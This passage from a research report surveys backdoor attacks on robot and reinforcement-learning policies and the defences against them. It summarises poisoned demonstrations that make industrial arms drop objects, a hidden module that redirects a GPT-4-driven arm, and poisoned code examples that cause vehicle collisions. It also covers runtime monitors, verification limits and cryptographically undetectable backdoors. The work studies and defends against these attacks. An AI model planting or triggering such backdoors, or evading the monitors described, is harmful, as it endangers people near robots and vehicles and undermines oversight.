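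The researchers tried 45 combinations of robot, safety method and amount of poisoning, and 40 met their conditions for a successful hidden attack, though some barely did. One four-legged robot's average cost rose only from 20.0 to 25.5, which could be chance given how much the runs varied.

### Searching for the trigger, then watching for its effects

The reinforcement-learning defences below look for a backdoor's effects on an agent's behaviour. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) is an early one for two-player contests like those in *BACKDOORL*. The defender trains a new opponent that earns reward when the suspect agent does badly. After a few moves the opponent stops, and the defender watches for another 50 steps. If the suspect collapses even though nothing is opposing it, the opponent has probably found a trigger.

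The researchers examined 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and classified all of them correctly. A single search often failed, and for backdoored ants it found a trigger from as few as 11.6% of random starting positions, so the method repeats the search from many positions. In several games, the movements it found looked close to the attacker's and had a similar effect, and the defender could use them to retrain the agent. Each search took about six hours on one older graphics card.

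*PolicyCleanse* depends on a suspect agent failing quickly and visibly, so it would be less useful against the backdoor in *PNAct*, which leaves the reward intact and raises only the cost. *PolicyCleanse* examines an agent before use, whereas two defences from 2026 monitor the agent while it runs.

*BehaviorGuard* compares the agent's choices with those it makes in clean runs. At each step $t$, the agent assigns a probability $p_{t,k}$ to each possible action $k$. From the clean runs, the defender knows the average $\mu_k$ and the usual spread $\sigma_k$ of that probability. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the drift score is

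$$D_t=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Suppose an agent has two actions, each with an average probability of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1. If the probabilities shift to 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 1. If they shift to 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 16. The alarm threshold is set so that 5% of clean steps exceed it, so the defence acts only after five high scores in a row. It then replaces about half of the agent's actions with reference actions from the clean runs.

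This defense raised the Breakout score with the trigger present from 33 to 518, above the 445 that the undefended agent scored without the trigger. The procedure took 35 minutes, including 1,000 test games, while one of the strongest rival methods needed nearly seven hours. Another rival method, whose mathematical guarantee a later chapter examines, scored only 212 at Breakout even without a trigger.

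The replacement actions would be a problem for a robot, however. In the single-agent version, the reference for step 30 is the most common action at step 30 of the clean runs, regardless of the current situation. That can work in a game that unfolds much the same way each time, but a car that steered according to earlier drives could leave the road. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may need recalibrating when conditions change, and they haven't tested attackers who try to keep the drift small.

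*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) requires even less access to the agent, using only its observations and actions, not its weights or action probabilities. The defence uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how uncertain its own predictions are. This uncertainty grows when an input is unlike the training data. The defender trains the model on 20,000 episodes from a clean environment, then treats high uncertainty at any step as a sign that a backdoor is active. Because the model takes whole episodes as input, the defence fills in the steps that haven't happened yet with pieces of recorded episodes.

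Guo and Huang measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Across seven games, *PolicyGuard* averaged 0.856 for triggers in the image and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's movements. An older method did better on image triggers, at 0.900, but it needs the agent's action probabilities. When the researchers put the malicious behaviour in a separate program that ran alongside the agent, the older method fell to 0.482, while *PolicyGuard* scored 0.868. An attack designed to evade *PolicyGuard* couldn't stay hidden without reducing the agent's normal performance.

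An AUROC of 0.86 still allows many mistakes. Against one recent attack on Pong, *PolicyGuard* detected 75.3% of backdoored steps and wrongly flagged 10.1% of clean ones. At that rate, a robot making 25 decisions a second would get about two or three false alarms a second. Requiring several alarms in a row, as *BehaviorGuard* does, would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

All three defence studies used Atari games or other simulated contests, and the attack studies above used games, simulators or recorded video. Clean runs are easy to collect in simulation. If a car company needed 20,000 clean drives of ten minutes each, it would have to record more than 3,300 hours of driving. It would also have to be sure that the trigger never appeared in those drives, which is hard to guarantee when the trigger is as ordinary as two cars passing at once. Otherwise, the defence would learn the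 backdoor's behaviour as normal.

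## Do these attacks work on real machines?

Researchers have tried backdoors on at least ten kinds of physical robot. The attacks often worked, but several of the studies used so few runs that their success rates are very uncertain. An attack on a real robot has to work even when the light changes, the camera moves or the gripper slips, whereas a trigger in a simulator can look exactly the same in every run.

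### Dropped screws on two industrial arms

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. They trained a small policy to turn camera images into movements for two tasks. One was to sort grey and black screws into separate containers. The other was to collect items from a table and place them on a tray by colour.

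The attack altered five demonstrations so that the arm dropped an object while lifting it, and used common workshop objects near the edge of the scene as triggers. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs, ranging from 8 to 10 out of every 10 depending on the arm and the task. Without the trigger, the backdoored policies completed the task in 37 of 40 runs.

The five poisoned episodes were a tenth of the training set, which implies only about 50 demonstrations in total. That share is much larger than in most of the studies above, though the paper describes the poison as a "minute fraction" of the demonstrated movements. The paper's text also says that the backdoor made the arm put objects in the wrong place, but its pictures show the arm dropping them. Dropping an object is easier to teach because the gripper only has to open.

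Zhang and colleagues don't report results for an unpoisoned policy, so it's unclear whether poisoning changed normal performance, although many buyers would accept 37 successes in 40. Without that comparison, the extra object alone might also have disturbed the arm, but this would be unlikely to make it drop the intended item so regularly.

### Painting over the trigger

The same study tested two defences on the sorting task, with five triggered runs for each. The first was extra training on clean data, in three amounts. The second works while the robot runs. It uses clean recordings to learn which parts of the image matter for the task, then checks how strongly the policy attends to the rest. If part of the background draws suspiciously strong attention, the defence paints over it before the image reaches the policy.

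| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, smallest amount | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Extra training, middle amount | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Extra training, largest amount | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Painting over the background | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The last row lists one attack and five completed tasks, which makes six outcomes in five runs. The arm may have dropped a screw, picked it up again and finished the job. The two counts might also come from different runs, or one might be a mistake. The paper doesn't say which. If the arm recovered, the defence let it finish the task but did not prevent the drop, which would matter a great deal if the arm were carrying something fragile or hot.

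Five runs are also very few. If painting over the background had no effect on the attack, a gap as wide as four against one would still appear in about one comparison in five. The rise in completed tasks from none to all five is much stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

The defence had little effect on speed. In ten minutes, a system with a powerful desktop graphics card completed 31 cycles without the defence and 32 with it. On a small computer designed for robots, the count fell from 32 to 29, or about 9%. The study doesn't report how often the defence painted over something harmless in clean runs. The defence assumes the trigger is in the background, so it offers no protection against a trigger word or a mark on an object the robot handles.

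Zhang and colleagues conclude that their attack bypasses conventional safety filters, which block commands that would break a physical limit, but they did not test it against one. Their argument is plausible, since an arm can drop a screw without moving too fast or pushing too hard. Whether a filter would have blocked the attack depends on the limits it was set to enforce.

### An extra module and two vehicles

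*TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) attacked a robot built from separate parts. GPT-4-turbo turned the user's instruction into steps, a vision model found the named objects in the camera image, and a program moved the arm to them. The attacker is a dishonest contractor who assembles the system and adds an extra model between GPT-4-turbo and the vision model. The contractor doesn't need access to anyone's training data.

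When a particular everyday object is in view, the extra model changes the list of objects the vision model should find. Depending on the version, the robot then swaps the two objects in its instruction, leaves everything where it is, or uses an object the attacker chose. A robot told to "put the rubbish in the bin" could instead try to put it in a person's hands.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model to do this. On a UR3e arm, the attack worked in 17% of runs, averaged over four vision models. They then used GPT-4o with hidden written instructions, and the average rose to 35–56%, depending on the attacker's aim. As in *Silent Sabotage*, this version involves no training, so it isn't strictly a backdoor.

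Success depended heavily on the vision model. The attack that substituted a new object worked in 83% of runs with one commercial model. It never worked with the open model MiniGPT-v2, but the robot completed only 31% of its ordinary tasks with that model. The extra model can change what the robot looks for, but the attack fails if the robot can't find that object.

Wang and colleagues describe their attack as the first physical backdoor attack on this kind of robot. However, *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), from August of the same year, also reports tests on two real vehicles. In that study, a language model writes a short program for each instruction, guided by worked examples, some of which the attacker has poisoned. An ordinary adverb in the instruction then makes the model write a program with a hidden fault, which takes effect only when the camera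 sees a certain picture.

The first vehicle was a Jetbot, a small wheeled robot, driving on an indoor track. It failed in 57 of 60 runs with the picture and 14 of 60 without it. The second was a pre-release version of a commercial self-driving vehicle on a closed road. It hit cardboard boxes in 8 of 10 runs with the picture and none of 10 without it. In the other two triggered runs, distance and viewing angle kept the camera from recognising the picture. In three of the collisions, the vehicle started to brake, but only in the last half-second.

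### How much can ten runs show?

The xArm dropped the screw in ten runs out of ten, which sounds conclusive. But suppose that the attack's true success rate is $p$ and that the runs are independent. The chance of ten successes in a row is then $p^{10}$. A standard 95% interval leaves out any value of $p$ that would make such a result less than 2.5% likely, so its lower end is where

$$p^{10}=0.025,\qquad p=0.025^{1/10}\approx 0.69$$

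An attack that succeeds in ten out of ten trials could still fail almost a third of the time. If it succeeds in eight out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

The table compares the main physical trials, with 95% intervals in brackets where the studies give enough information to calculate them.

| Study | Machine and task | What counted as an attack | Triggered runs | Clean success | Attack success |
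|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | FANUC arm, sorting | Planted error | 10 | 8/10 | 9/10 (55–100%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | FANUC arm, boxing | Planted error | 10 | 10/10 | 9/10 (55–100%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | xArm, sorting | Planted error | 10 | 10/10 | 10/10 (69–100%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | xArm, boxing | Planted error | 10 | 9/10 | 8/10 (44–97%) |
| Huang and colleagues | AgileX PiPER arm, four tasks | Attacker's task completed | 80 | 48/80 | 46/80 (46–69%) |
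| Li and colleagues | Franka arm, cup on plate | Attacker's task completed | Up to 200 | 60% | 50% (43–57% at best) |
| Li and colleagues | Franka arm, gripper attack | Gripper opened | Up to 200 | – | 20% (15–26% at best) |
| *!Imperio, smolVLA* | SO-101 arm, Lego brick | Task failed | 90 | About 50% | 90/90 (96–100%) |
| *State Backdoor* | SO-101 arm, five tasks | Task failed | 100 per task | 79–97% | 90–98% |
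| Wang and colleagues | UR3e arm, 18 instructions, object substituted | Attacker's action | 54 per vision model | 31–89% | 0–83% |
| *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* | Jetbot, three driving tasks | Task failed | 60 | 46/60 | 57/60 (86–99%) |
| *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* | Commercial vehicle, stopping | Collision | 10 | 10/10 | 8/10 (44–97%) |
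| *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* | TurtleBot3, navigation | Attacker's manoeuvre | Not given | 89–91% | 76–84% |

Some of these run counts are less informative than they look. Li and colleagues report 200 trials without saying how many included the trigger, so their intervals could be wider. *State Backdoor* reports 100 trials per task but gives rates such as 98.3%, which a single set of 100 pass-or-fail trials can't produce. Wang and colleagues ran the same 18 instructions three times. For their 83% result, each round had 15 successes, so the repeats may have added little information. Counting only the 18 instructions gives an interval of 59% to 96%.

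The intervals account only for chance variation between test runs. Results could also vary with the room and with chance in training, which can determine whether a policy learns a backdoor at all.

As in simulation, the highest attack success rates come mostly from studies that counted any failure by the robot as a success for the attacker. Attackers got the arm to complete a whole task of their choosing in only 50% to 58% of runs. When Huang and colleagues measured both outcomes on the same arm, their attack ruined the user's task in 72 of 80 runs but achieved the attacker's goal, putting an extra cup on a plate, in 46.

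In the hardest of the four tasks, the arm completed the user's job in 6 of 20 clean runs and the attacker's job in 14 of 20 triggered runs, because the attacker had chosen an easier job. A robot that often fails at the user's job can therefore still do the attacker's fairly reliably.

The table leaves out demonstrations without a success rate, such as the toy-knife demonstration in MuTRAP and a recording in *TMT* of an arm that picks up a knife instead of a carrot. The "Physical-Robot Validation" section of *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* describes movements that the researchers scripted by hand. No poisoned policy controlled the arm, so that demonstration isn't evidence that the attack works on hardware.

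### Why triggers fail outside the simulator

Moving to hardware doesn't weaken every attack equally. The gripper attack worked in 94% of simulated runs on π0-fast but 20% of runs on the Franka arm. BackdoorVLA, which makes the arm carry out the attacker's task, scored 48% in simulation with the same model and 50% on the arm. Li and colleagues describe their real-world results as lower than the simulated ones, but for BackdoorVLA this is true only if the 50% is compared with the simulated average for three models.

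The triggers may explain the difference. On the Franka arm, the gripper attack relied on an object that the camera had to recognise, whereas BackdoorVLA used both an object and a word, and lighting doesn't affect the word. It doesn't affect the posture trigger in *State Backdoor* either.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* is the most direct test of this problem. Its robot, a TurtleBot3, had to navigate to a goal without hitting anything, using a camera and a lidar. The trigger was a small printed patch on the floor, meant to make the robot turn, stop or drive straight at an obstacle. The patch changes the camera image but not the lidar readings, so the policy receives the same trigger with different lidar readings each time.

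The researchers trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on the real robot. Three earlier attacks, including *TrojDRL*, succeeded in 12% to 57% of trials. The researchers' own attack, designed for changing conditions, succeeded in 76% to 84%. When they trained it without varying the patch's brightness, angle and size, among other things, its success rate fell from 83.5% to 56.7%. Lighting and viewpoint matter, but an attacker can prepare for changes in them.

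The fine-tuned model in *TrojanRobot* responded correctly to 38% of triggered photos from the phone camera that had supplied its training images, compared with 32% and 22% of those from two robot cameras.

### Would an attacker bother?

Researchers planted every backdoor in the table themselves, on machines they had set up. They also chose where to put the trigger, and some tested the robot exactly where they had recorded its demonstrations. For instance, the Lego arm in *!Imperio, smolVLA* worked against a plain white background under a camera on a fixed pole. Bühler and Schutera warn that results may differ in less controlled places. These trials show what a backdoor can do once installed, but not how common backdoors are in robots that do real work.

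An attacker may also have easier options. The remote-access service in the Unitree Go1 robot dog, described in the first chapter, was a conventional software flaw that gave complete control without any poisoned data. The contractor in *TrojanRobot* could cause trouble with a few lines of ordinary code. Someone who can place an object in front of a robot's camera may also be able to block the robot's path.

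Li and colleagues also tested a printed patch meant to confuse a policy without any tampering during training. The Franka arm failed in 42.5% of trials with the patch in view. But their backdoored policies failed in 40% of runs with no trigger, so if the policy in the patch test was about equally skilful, the patch had almost no effect.

Conventional security flaws can also make poisoning easier. An attacker who takes control of a robot remotely may be able to replace its policy file, and the new policy would keep misbehaving after the owner fixed the flaw. Flaws like the Go1's are a separate problem from poisoned policies, but they show how accessible some commercial robots are to attackers.

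An attacker who only uploads demonstrations needs no such flaw, and one upload could affect every policy later trained on the dataset. The Lego attack needed only three poisoned episodes and the attack on the industrial arms only five, though a much larger dataset might require more.

An attack also does not have to work every time. The gripper attack worked in only 20% of trials on the Franka arm. But if a trigger object stayed on the table and each task carried an independent 20% risk, the arm would have about an 89% chance of dropping its load at least once in ten tasks ($1-0.8^{10}$).

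Normal use might never reveal that a backdoor caused a robot's failure. The industrial arms worked well without the trigger but dropped a screw when it appeared, which a factory would probably record as a bad grip. To confirm a backdoor, an investigator would have to suspect the policy, find the trigger and show that the misbehaviour came and went with it. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack.

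The risk depends largely on the source of a policy's training data and base model. A factory that records its own demonstrations and starts from a base model it has good reason to trust is probably at greater risk from an unpatched network service or an unreliable gripper than from a backdoor. A company that trains on strangers' recordings gives them much the same access that the researchers had in the Lego experiment.

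## Can testing or proof rule a backdoor out?

The buyer of a robot policy can run it many times and watch for misbehaviour, or try to prove mathematically that it will never misbehave. Either approach can support strong claims about ordinary failures. Backdoors are harder to rule out because only the attacker knows the trigger.

### What a perfect test record proves

Suppose a robot gets through $n$ independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a record would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

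$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Each result in *BadVLA* comes from roughly 60 runs. Even if all 60 were perfect, they would rule out only failure rates above about 5%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 perfect runs, or 125 hours if each lasts 15 seconds. One robot could finish in just over five days if something reset the scene after every run.

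But few robot policies have a perfect record. Suppose a policy fails 5% of its ordinary tasks and a backdoor makes one more run in a thousand fail, raising the failure rate to 5.1%. Even a tester who knew the 5% exactly would need about 180,000 runs to distinguish the difference from chance. It's easier to count one specific harmful event, such as letting go of a load in mid-air, because a good policy should almost never do it, and the 3/n bound then applies to that event.

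The bound also assumes that the test conditions match those of the robot's later work. If the trigger appears in a share $q$ of runs, the overall failure rate is

$$p=q\,p_{\text{trigger}}+(1-q)\,p_{\text{clean}}$$

where $p_{\text{trigger}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ are the failure rates with and without the trigger. In tests that never include the trigger, $q$ is zero, so a million of them would reveal nothing about $p_{\text{trigger}}$. Copying everyday conditions may not help either. A trigger that turns up by chance in one run out of 100,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing at all in 30,000 tests. Once the robot is at work, an attacker who puts the trigger in front of its camera raises $q$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1.

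### Searching for the trigger

Testers could deliberately place possible triggers in the robot's scene. Trying 1,000 everyday objects in 20 positions across ten tasks would take 200,000 runs, or about 35 days. A company could do this for a valuable robot, especially in simulation, but testers would see each object in only one colour, size and orientation, and would run each combination of object, position and task only once.

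Testing can miss backdoors like those in earlier chapters. Some didn't activate when a packet was the wrong colour or a cup was the right way up. The gripper attack on the Franka arm worked in only 20% of trials, so a single run would probably miss it. A tester would need 14 runs of each combination of test conditions to have a 95% chance of seeing such an attack succeed at least once.

| What the tester tries, on ten tasks | Runs | Time at 15 seconds a run |
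|---|---|---|
| 1,000 objects in 20 positions | 200,000 | 35 days |
| The same, with 14 runs of each | 2.8 million | 16 months |
| Starting postures, with six joints at ten settings each | 10 million | nearly 5 years |
| Every pair of the 1,000 objects, in every pair of positions | 1.9 billion | about 900 years |

A thousand simulators running at once would cut the 900 years to about 11 months. But the table leaves out trigger words, sequences of events, and triggers that combine a word with an object, as BackdoorVLA's did. A simulator also has to show an object much as the robot's real camera would see it.

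Testers may still find a backdoor by chance, because some backdoors, such as the one meant to be triggered by a yellow delivery rider, also respond to similar objects. A broad search is therefore worth doing, though finding nothing is weak evidence that the policy has no backdoor. A buyer who has the policy's weights can also use them to guide the search, as the next chapter explains.

### Test driving and rare failures

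Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem with ordinary rare failures. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This is the 3/n bound again. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

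A real fleet would probably not have a perfect record over that distance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years, to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. The estimate requires about 96 deaths, and safer cars would have to drive even farther to reach that number. More common failures need much less driving. A few million miles without an injury or a crash would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on those measures.

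Ordinary failures become easier to measure as the cars drive further, because dangerous situations arise about as often in testing as in later use. But an attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs naturally, wait until the cars are on the road, and present it at the worst moment. A record of 275 million clean miles puts no upper limit on how often the cars would crash when shown the trigger. Ordinary accidents are also scattered over time, whereas an attacker could show the same trigger to many cars on one day, and all of them might be running the same policy.

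Road testing would work better against a trigger that ordinary traffic produces, such as the double pass described earlier.

### Proving a limit for every input

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether. Given a controller $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of safe outputs $S$, the verifier tries to prove that

$$f(x)\in S\quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

Such a proof would cover every trigger in $X$, including those nobody had thought of. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a study of networks that locate key points in images, describes three families of methods. The first calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer, the second uses optimisation to look for a counterexample, and the third combines a search with either technique.

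The layer-by-layer method is easy to follow on a tiny invented controller, which sets a robot's speed near a person. Its inputs are the distance to the person, $d$, from 0.2 to 0.4 metres, and the robot's current speed, $v$, from 0 to 0.1 metres per second. It has two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its output $y$ is the new speed:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;d-v),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;d+v-0.3),\qquad y=0.5\,h_1+0.5\,h_2$$

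The largest possible value of $d-v$ is 0.4, so $h_1$ is at most 0.4. The largest possible value of $d+v-0.3$ is 0.2, so $h_2$ is at most 0.2. The output therefore cannot exceed 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres per second. If the speed limit is 0.3 metres per second, this proves that no combination of distance and speed in those ranges can make the controller exceed it.

If the limit were 0.28, this calculation would fail to prove that the controller stays within it, even though the controller never exceeds 0.25. The calculation assumes both neurons can reach their maximum at the same time, but $h_1$ is largest when the robot is standing still and $h_2$ is largest when it is moving fastest. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the speed range in half and checking each half separately. Each half gives an upper bound of 0.275, which is below the limit.

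Splitting takes little computation with two inputs, but halving the range of each of ten inputs gives 1,024 pieces to check, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. A robot also acts in a loop, so the verifier has to track the whole range of possible situations from one step to the next, and the overestimates can accumulate.

The controllers that researchers have verified are small. According to *From Decoupled to Coupled*, they generally consist of several fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights. OpenVLA has about half a million times as many weights. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues list certified robustness over a robot's whole trajectory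 as an open problem.

### Describing the right behaviour

More computing power wouldn't be enough to verify a VLA, because someone also has to write down what to prove. A rule like "never move faster than 0.3 metres per second" is easy to state mathematically, but a task like "put the cup the user meant on the plate" is not. The set $X$ would have to contain every camera image of a cup and a plate in which the robot ought to do the task. Nobody can define that set as ranges of pixel values, because a cup can appear anywhere in the image, in any colour and any light. The safe set $S$ is no easier to define, since many movements would put the cup on the plate and the right one depends on where the arm is now.

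Verifiers of image networks often prove only that slightly changing the pixels of a given image won't change the output much. Putting a mug on the table changes thousands of pixels by a lot, so such a proof wouldn't cover a mug as a trigger. If the mug were already in the image, the proof might only confirm that small pixel changes wouldn't alter the harmful movement much.

Another approach, used in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), replaces the camera with a learned model that generates images, so that the proof can cover a range of situations instead of a range of pixel values. This makes camera-based controllers easier to verify, but the proof covers only images the model can generate. If the trigger never appeared in the model's training images, the proof would probably miss it, as ordinary tests do.

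Limits on speed, force and position are still the most practical properties to prove, and a separate safety filter can enforce them on a policy too large to verify. But these limits wouldn't have stopped the industrial arms from dropping screws.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor, then charge applicants for tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

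The proofs apply to any observer whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A backdoor is undetectable if every test $T$ that such an observer could run satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr[T(\text{backdoored model})=1]-\Pr[T(\text{clean model})=1]\Big|\le\text{negl}(n)$$

Here $T=1$ means that the test raises an alarm, and $n$ is a security parameter, similar to the length of a cryptographic key. The term $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$, so the test raises an alarm almost equally often for both kinds of model.

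The results depend on what the observer can see.

| | Observer can only query the model | Observer also has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard for one type, and the planted clique problem for the other |
| What the observer can't do | Find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
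| After seeing a triggered input | Still can't make a new one | Can trigger the backdoor on any input |

One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a grid with many dimensions, and they are the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of points in a random network that are all connected to each other.

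The result for observers who have the weights holds even if the customer specifies the training data and algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring a cryptographic proof that the provider ran every part of the training honestly, including its random choices. That could work for a customer who only rents computing power, but it's much harder if the customer is also paying for the provider's expertise.

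The theorems also limit formal verification. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that small input changes can't fool, and an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A fast verifier that approved the clean classifiers and rejected the backdoored ones would tell them apart, which the theorems rule out. So a fast verifier that never approves a backdoored classifier must also reject nearly every clean one.

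These results don't show that backdoors in today's robots are undetectable. The stronger result doesn't cover VLAs, which have far more than one hidden layer. The weaker result covers any classifier, but its backdoor wasn't designed to be hidden from someone who reads the weights. The backdoor's trigger is also a precise numerical pattern, which a moving camera would tend to blur, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that a modified version could tolerate some noise.

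### When the attacker only poisons the data

Someone who just uploads demonstrations has less power than a dishonest training company. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels in poisoned training data, the rule can't be secret in the cryptographic sense. (In robot data, the recorded movements play the part of the labels.)

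Training on the poisoned data is itself a way to learn the backdoor's rule. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, some with the trigger and some without, can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker could not have planted it by poisoning the data either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of rule, each based on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

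The proof is most useful after an incident. If a few poisoned episodes were enough to plant a backdoor, a few recordings of the robot misbehaving, along with plenty of normal ones, might be enough to work out what set it off. The proof doesn't help a defender find the first trigger or discover that there is a backdoor, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights or tampers with other parts of the training.

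### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them. They compare it to handwashing, which people do without checking for germs first and which does no harm if there are none.

A defender can avoid running the model directly on an input that an attacker may have chosen. Suppose the correct output is $2x+1$, but a backdoor makes the model return 100 when $x=3$. To find the answer for 3, the defender can run the model on 1 and 2 instead, get 3 and 5, and extend the line to 7. The defender picks the other points at random, repeats the process and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't change the result.

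This defence works only if the defender knows roughly what kind of function the correct outputs follow. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks in which the true outputs are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. The model must also be accurate on average, which the defender can check with ordinary tests. The defence requires no other assumption about the model and no access to its weights. In the basic linear case, the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but the error can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

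This kind of method might suit a low-level motor controller whose correct output is nearly proportional to its inputs. The guarantee doesn't extend to a VLA, because the right movement for a camera image of a cluttered table is far from a linear function of the pixels.

Randomised smoothing looks similar but is weaker against backdoors. It adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers, which helps if only a few nearby inputs give the wrong answer. But an attacker can make the model answer wrongly for every input near a chosen one, with almost no effect on its average accuracy. An object used as a trigger also changes the image far more than the noise does.

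### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used a game to study when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. The attacker picks a function and a distribution of inputs, and one input is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker must change the function's output on the trigger, but can change it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs in total. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

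With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender wins reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

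The winning strategy is to learn what the function should do from its behaviour on random inputs, predict its output on the suspicious input, and compare that prediction with the actual output. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the attacker has altered the function on one input in a million. A predictor trained on 30,000 random examples would be wrong at most about 3.3% of the time on a clean function, and there is about a 3% chance that those examples include an altered one. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote makes the defence more reliable.

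A defender with realistic computing power can defend against backdoors whenever they can efficiently learn the class of functions, and in some other cases too. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. This class includes large neural networks, though some of them may still be defensible.

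These results require the trigger to be chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues explain that planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the positive results apply only to an attacker more restricted than those in this report's robot studies.

### Keeping only what clean runs contain

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for agents that act over many steps. The defender runs the agent where the trigger can't appear and records the agent's observations. Each observation is a list of numbers, and in these clean runs most of the variation usually lies along a limited number of directions, which make up the "safe subspace". Before the agent receives a new observation, the defence projects it onto this subspace,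 which removes the part that lies outside.

Suppose each observation has two numbers, and in clean runs the first varies while the second is always zero. If a trigger changes (3, 0) to (3, 5), the projection restores (3, 0) and the agent never receives the trigger, but the projection does not alter a trigger that changes (3, 0) to (5, 0).

Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, set out the guarantee in full while adapting the defence to software that controls mobile phone networks:

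$$V^*-V\le\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}+\epsilon$$

$V^*$ is the highest expected total reward without an attack, and $V$ is the protected agent's expected total reward with the trigger present. $L$ limits how sharply the agent's behaviour changes with its observations, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $k$ is the number of directions kept. Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of clean variation in a discarded direction, so the square root measures the useful information lost. $\epsilon$ is the error from having a limited number of clean observations.

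According to Bharti and colleagues, the number of clean samples the defence needs is proportional to $D/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$, where $D$ is the length of an observation. With 160 numbers per observation, $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 1 out of a possible total reward of 100, this comes to 16 billion, ignoring constants. In practice the defence may need far fewer, as Uddin and colleagues found that as few as eight were enough in their tests.

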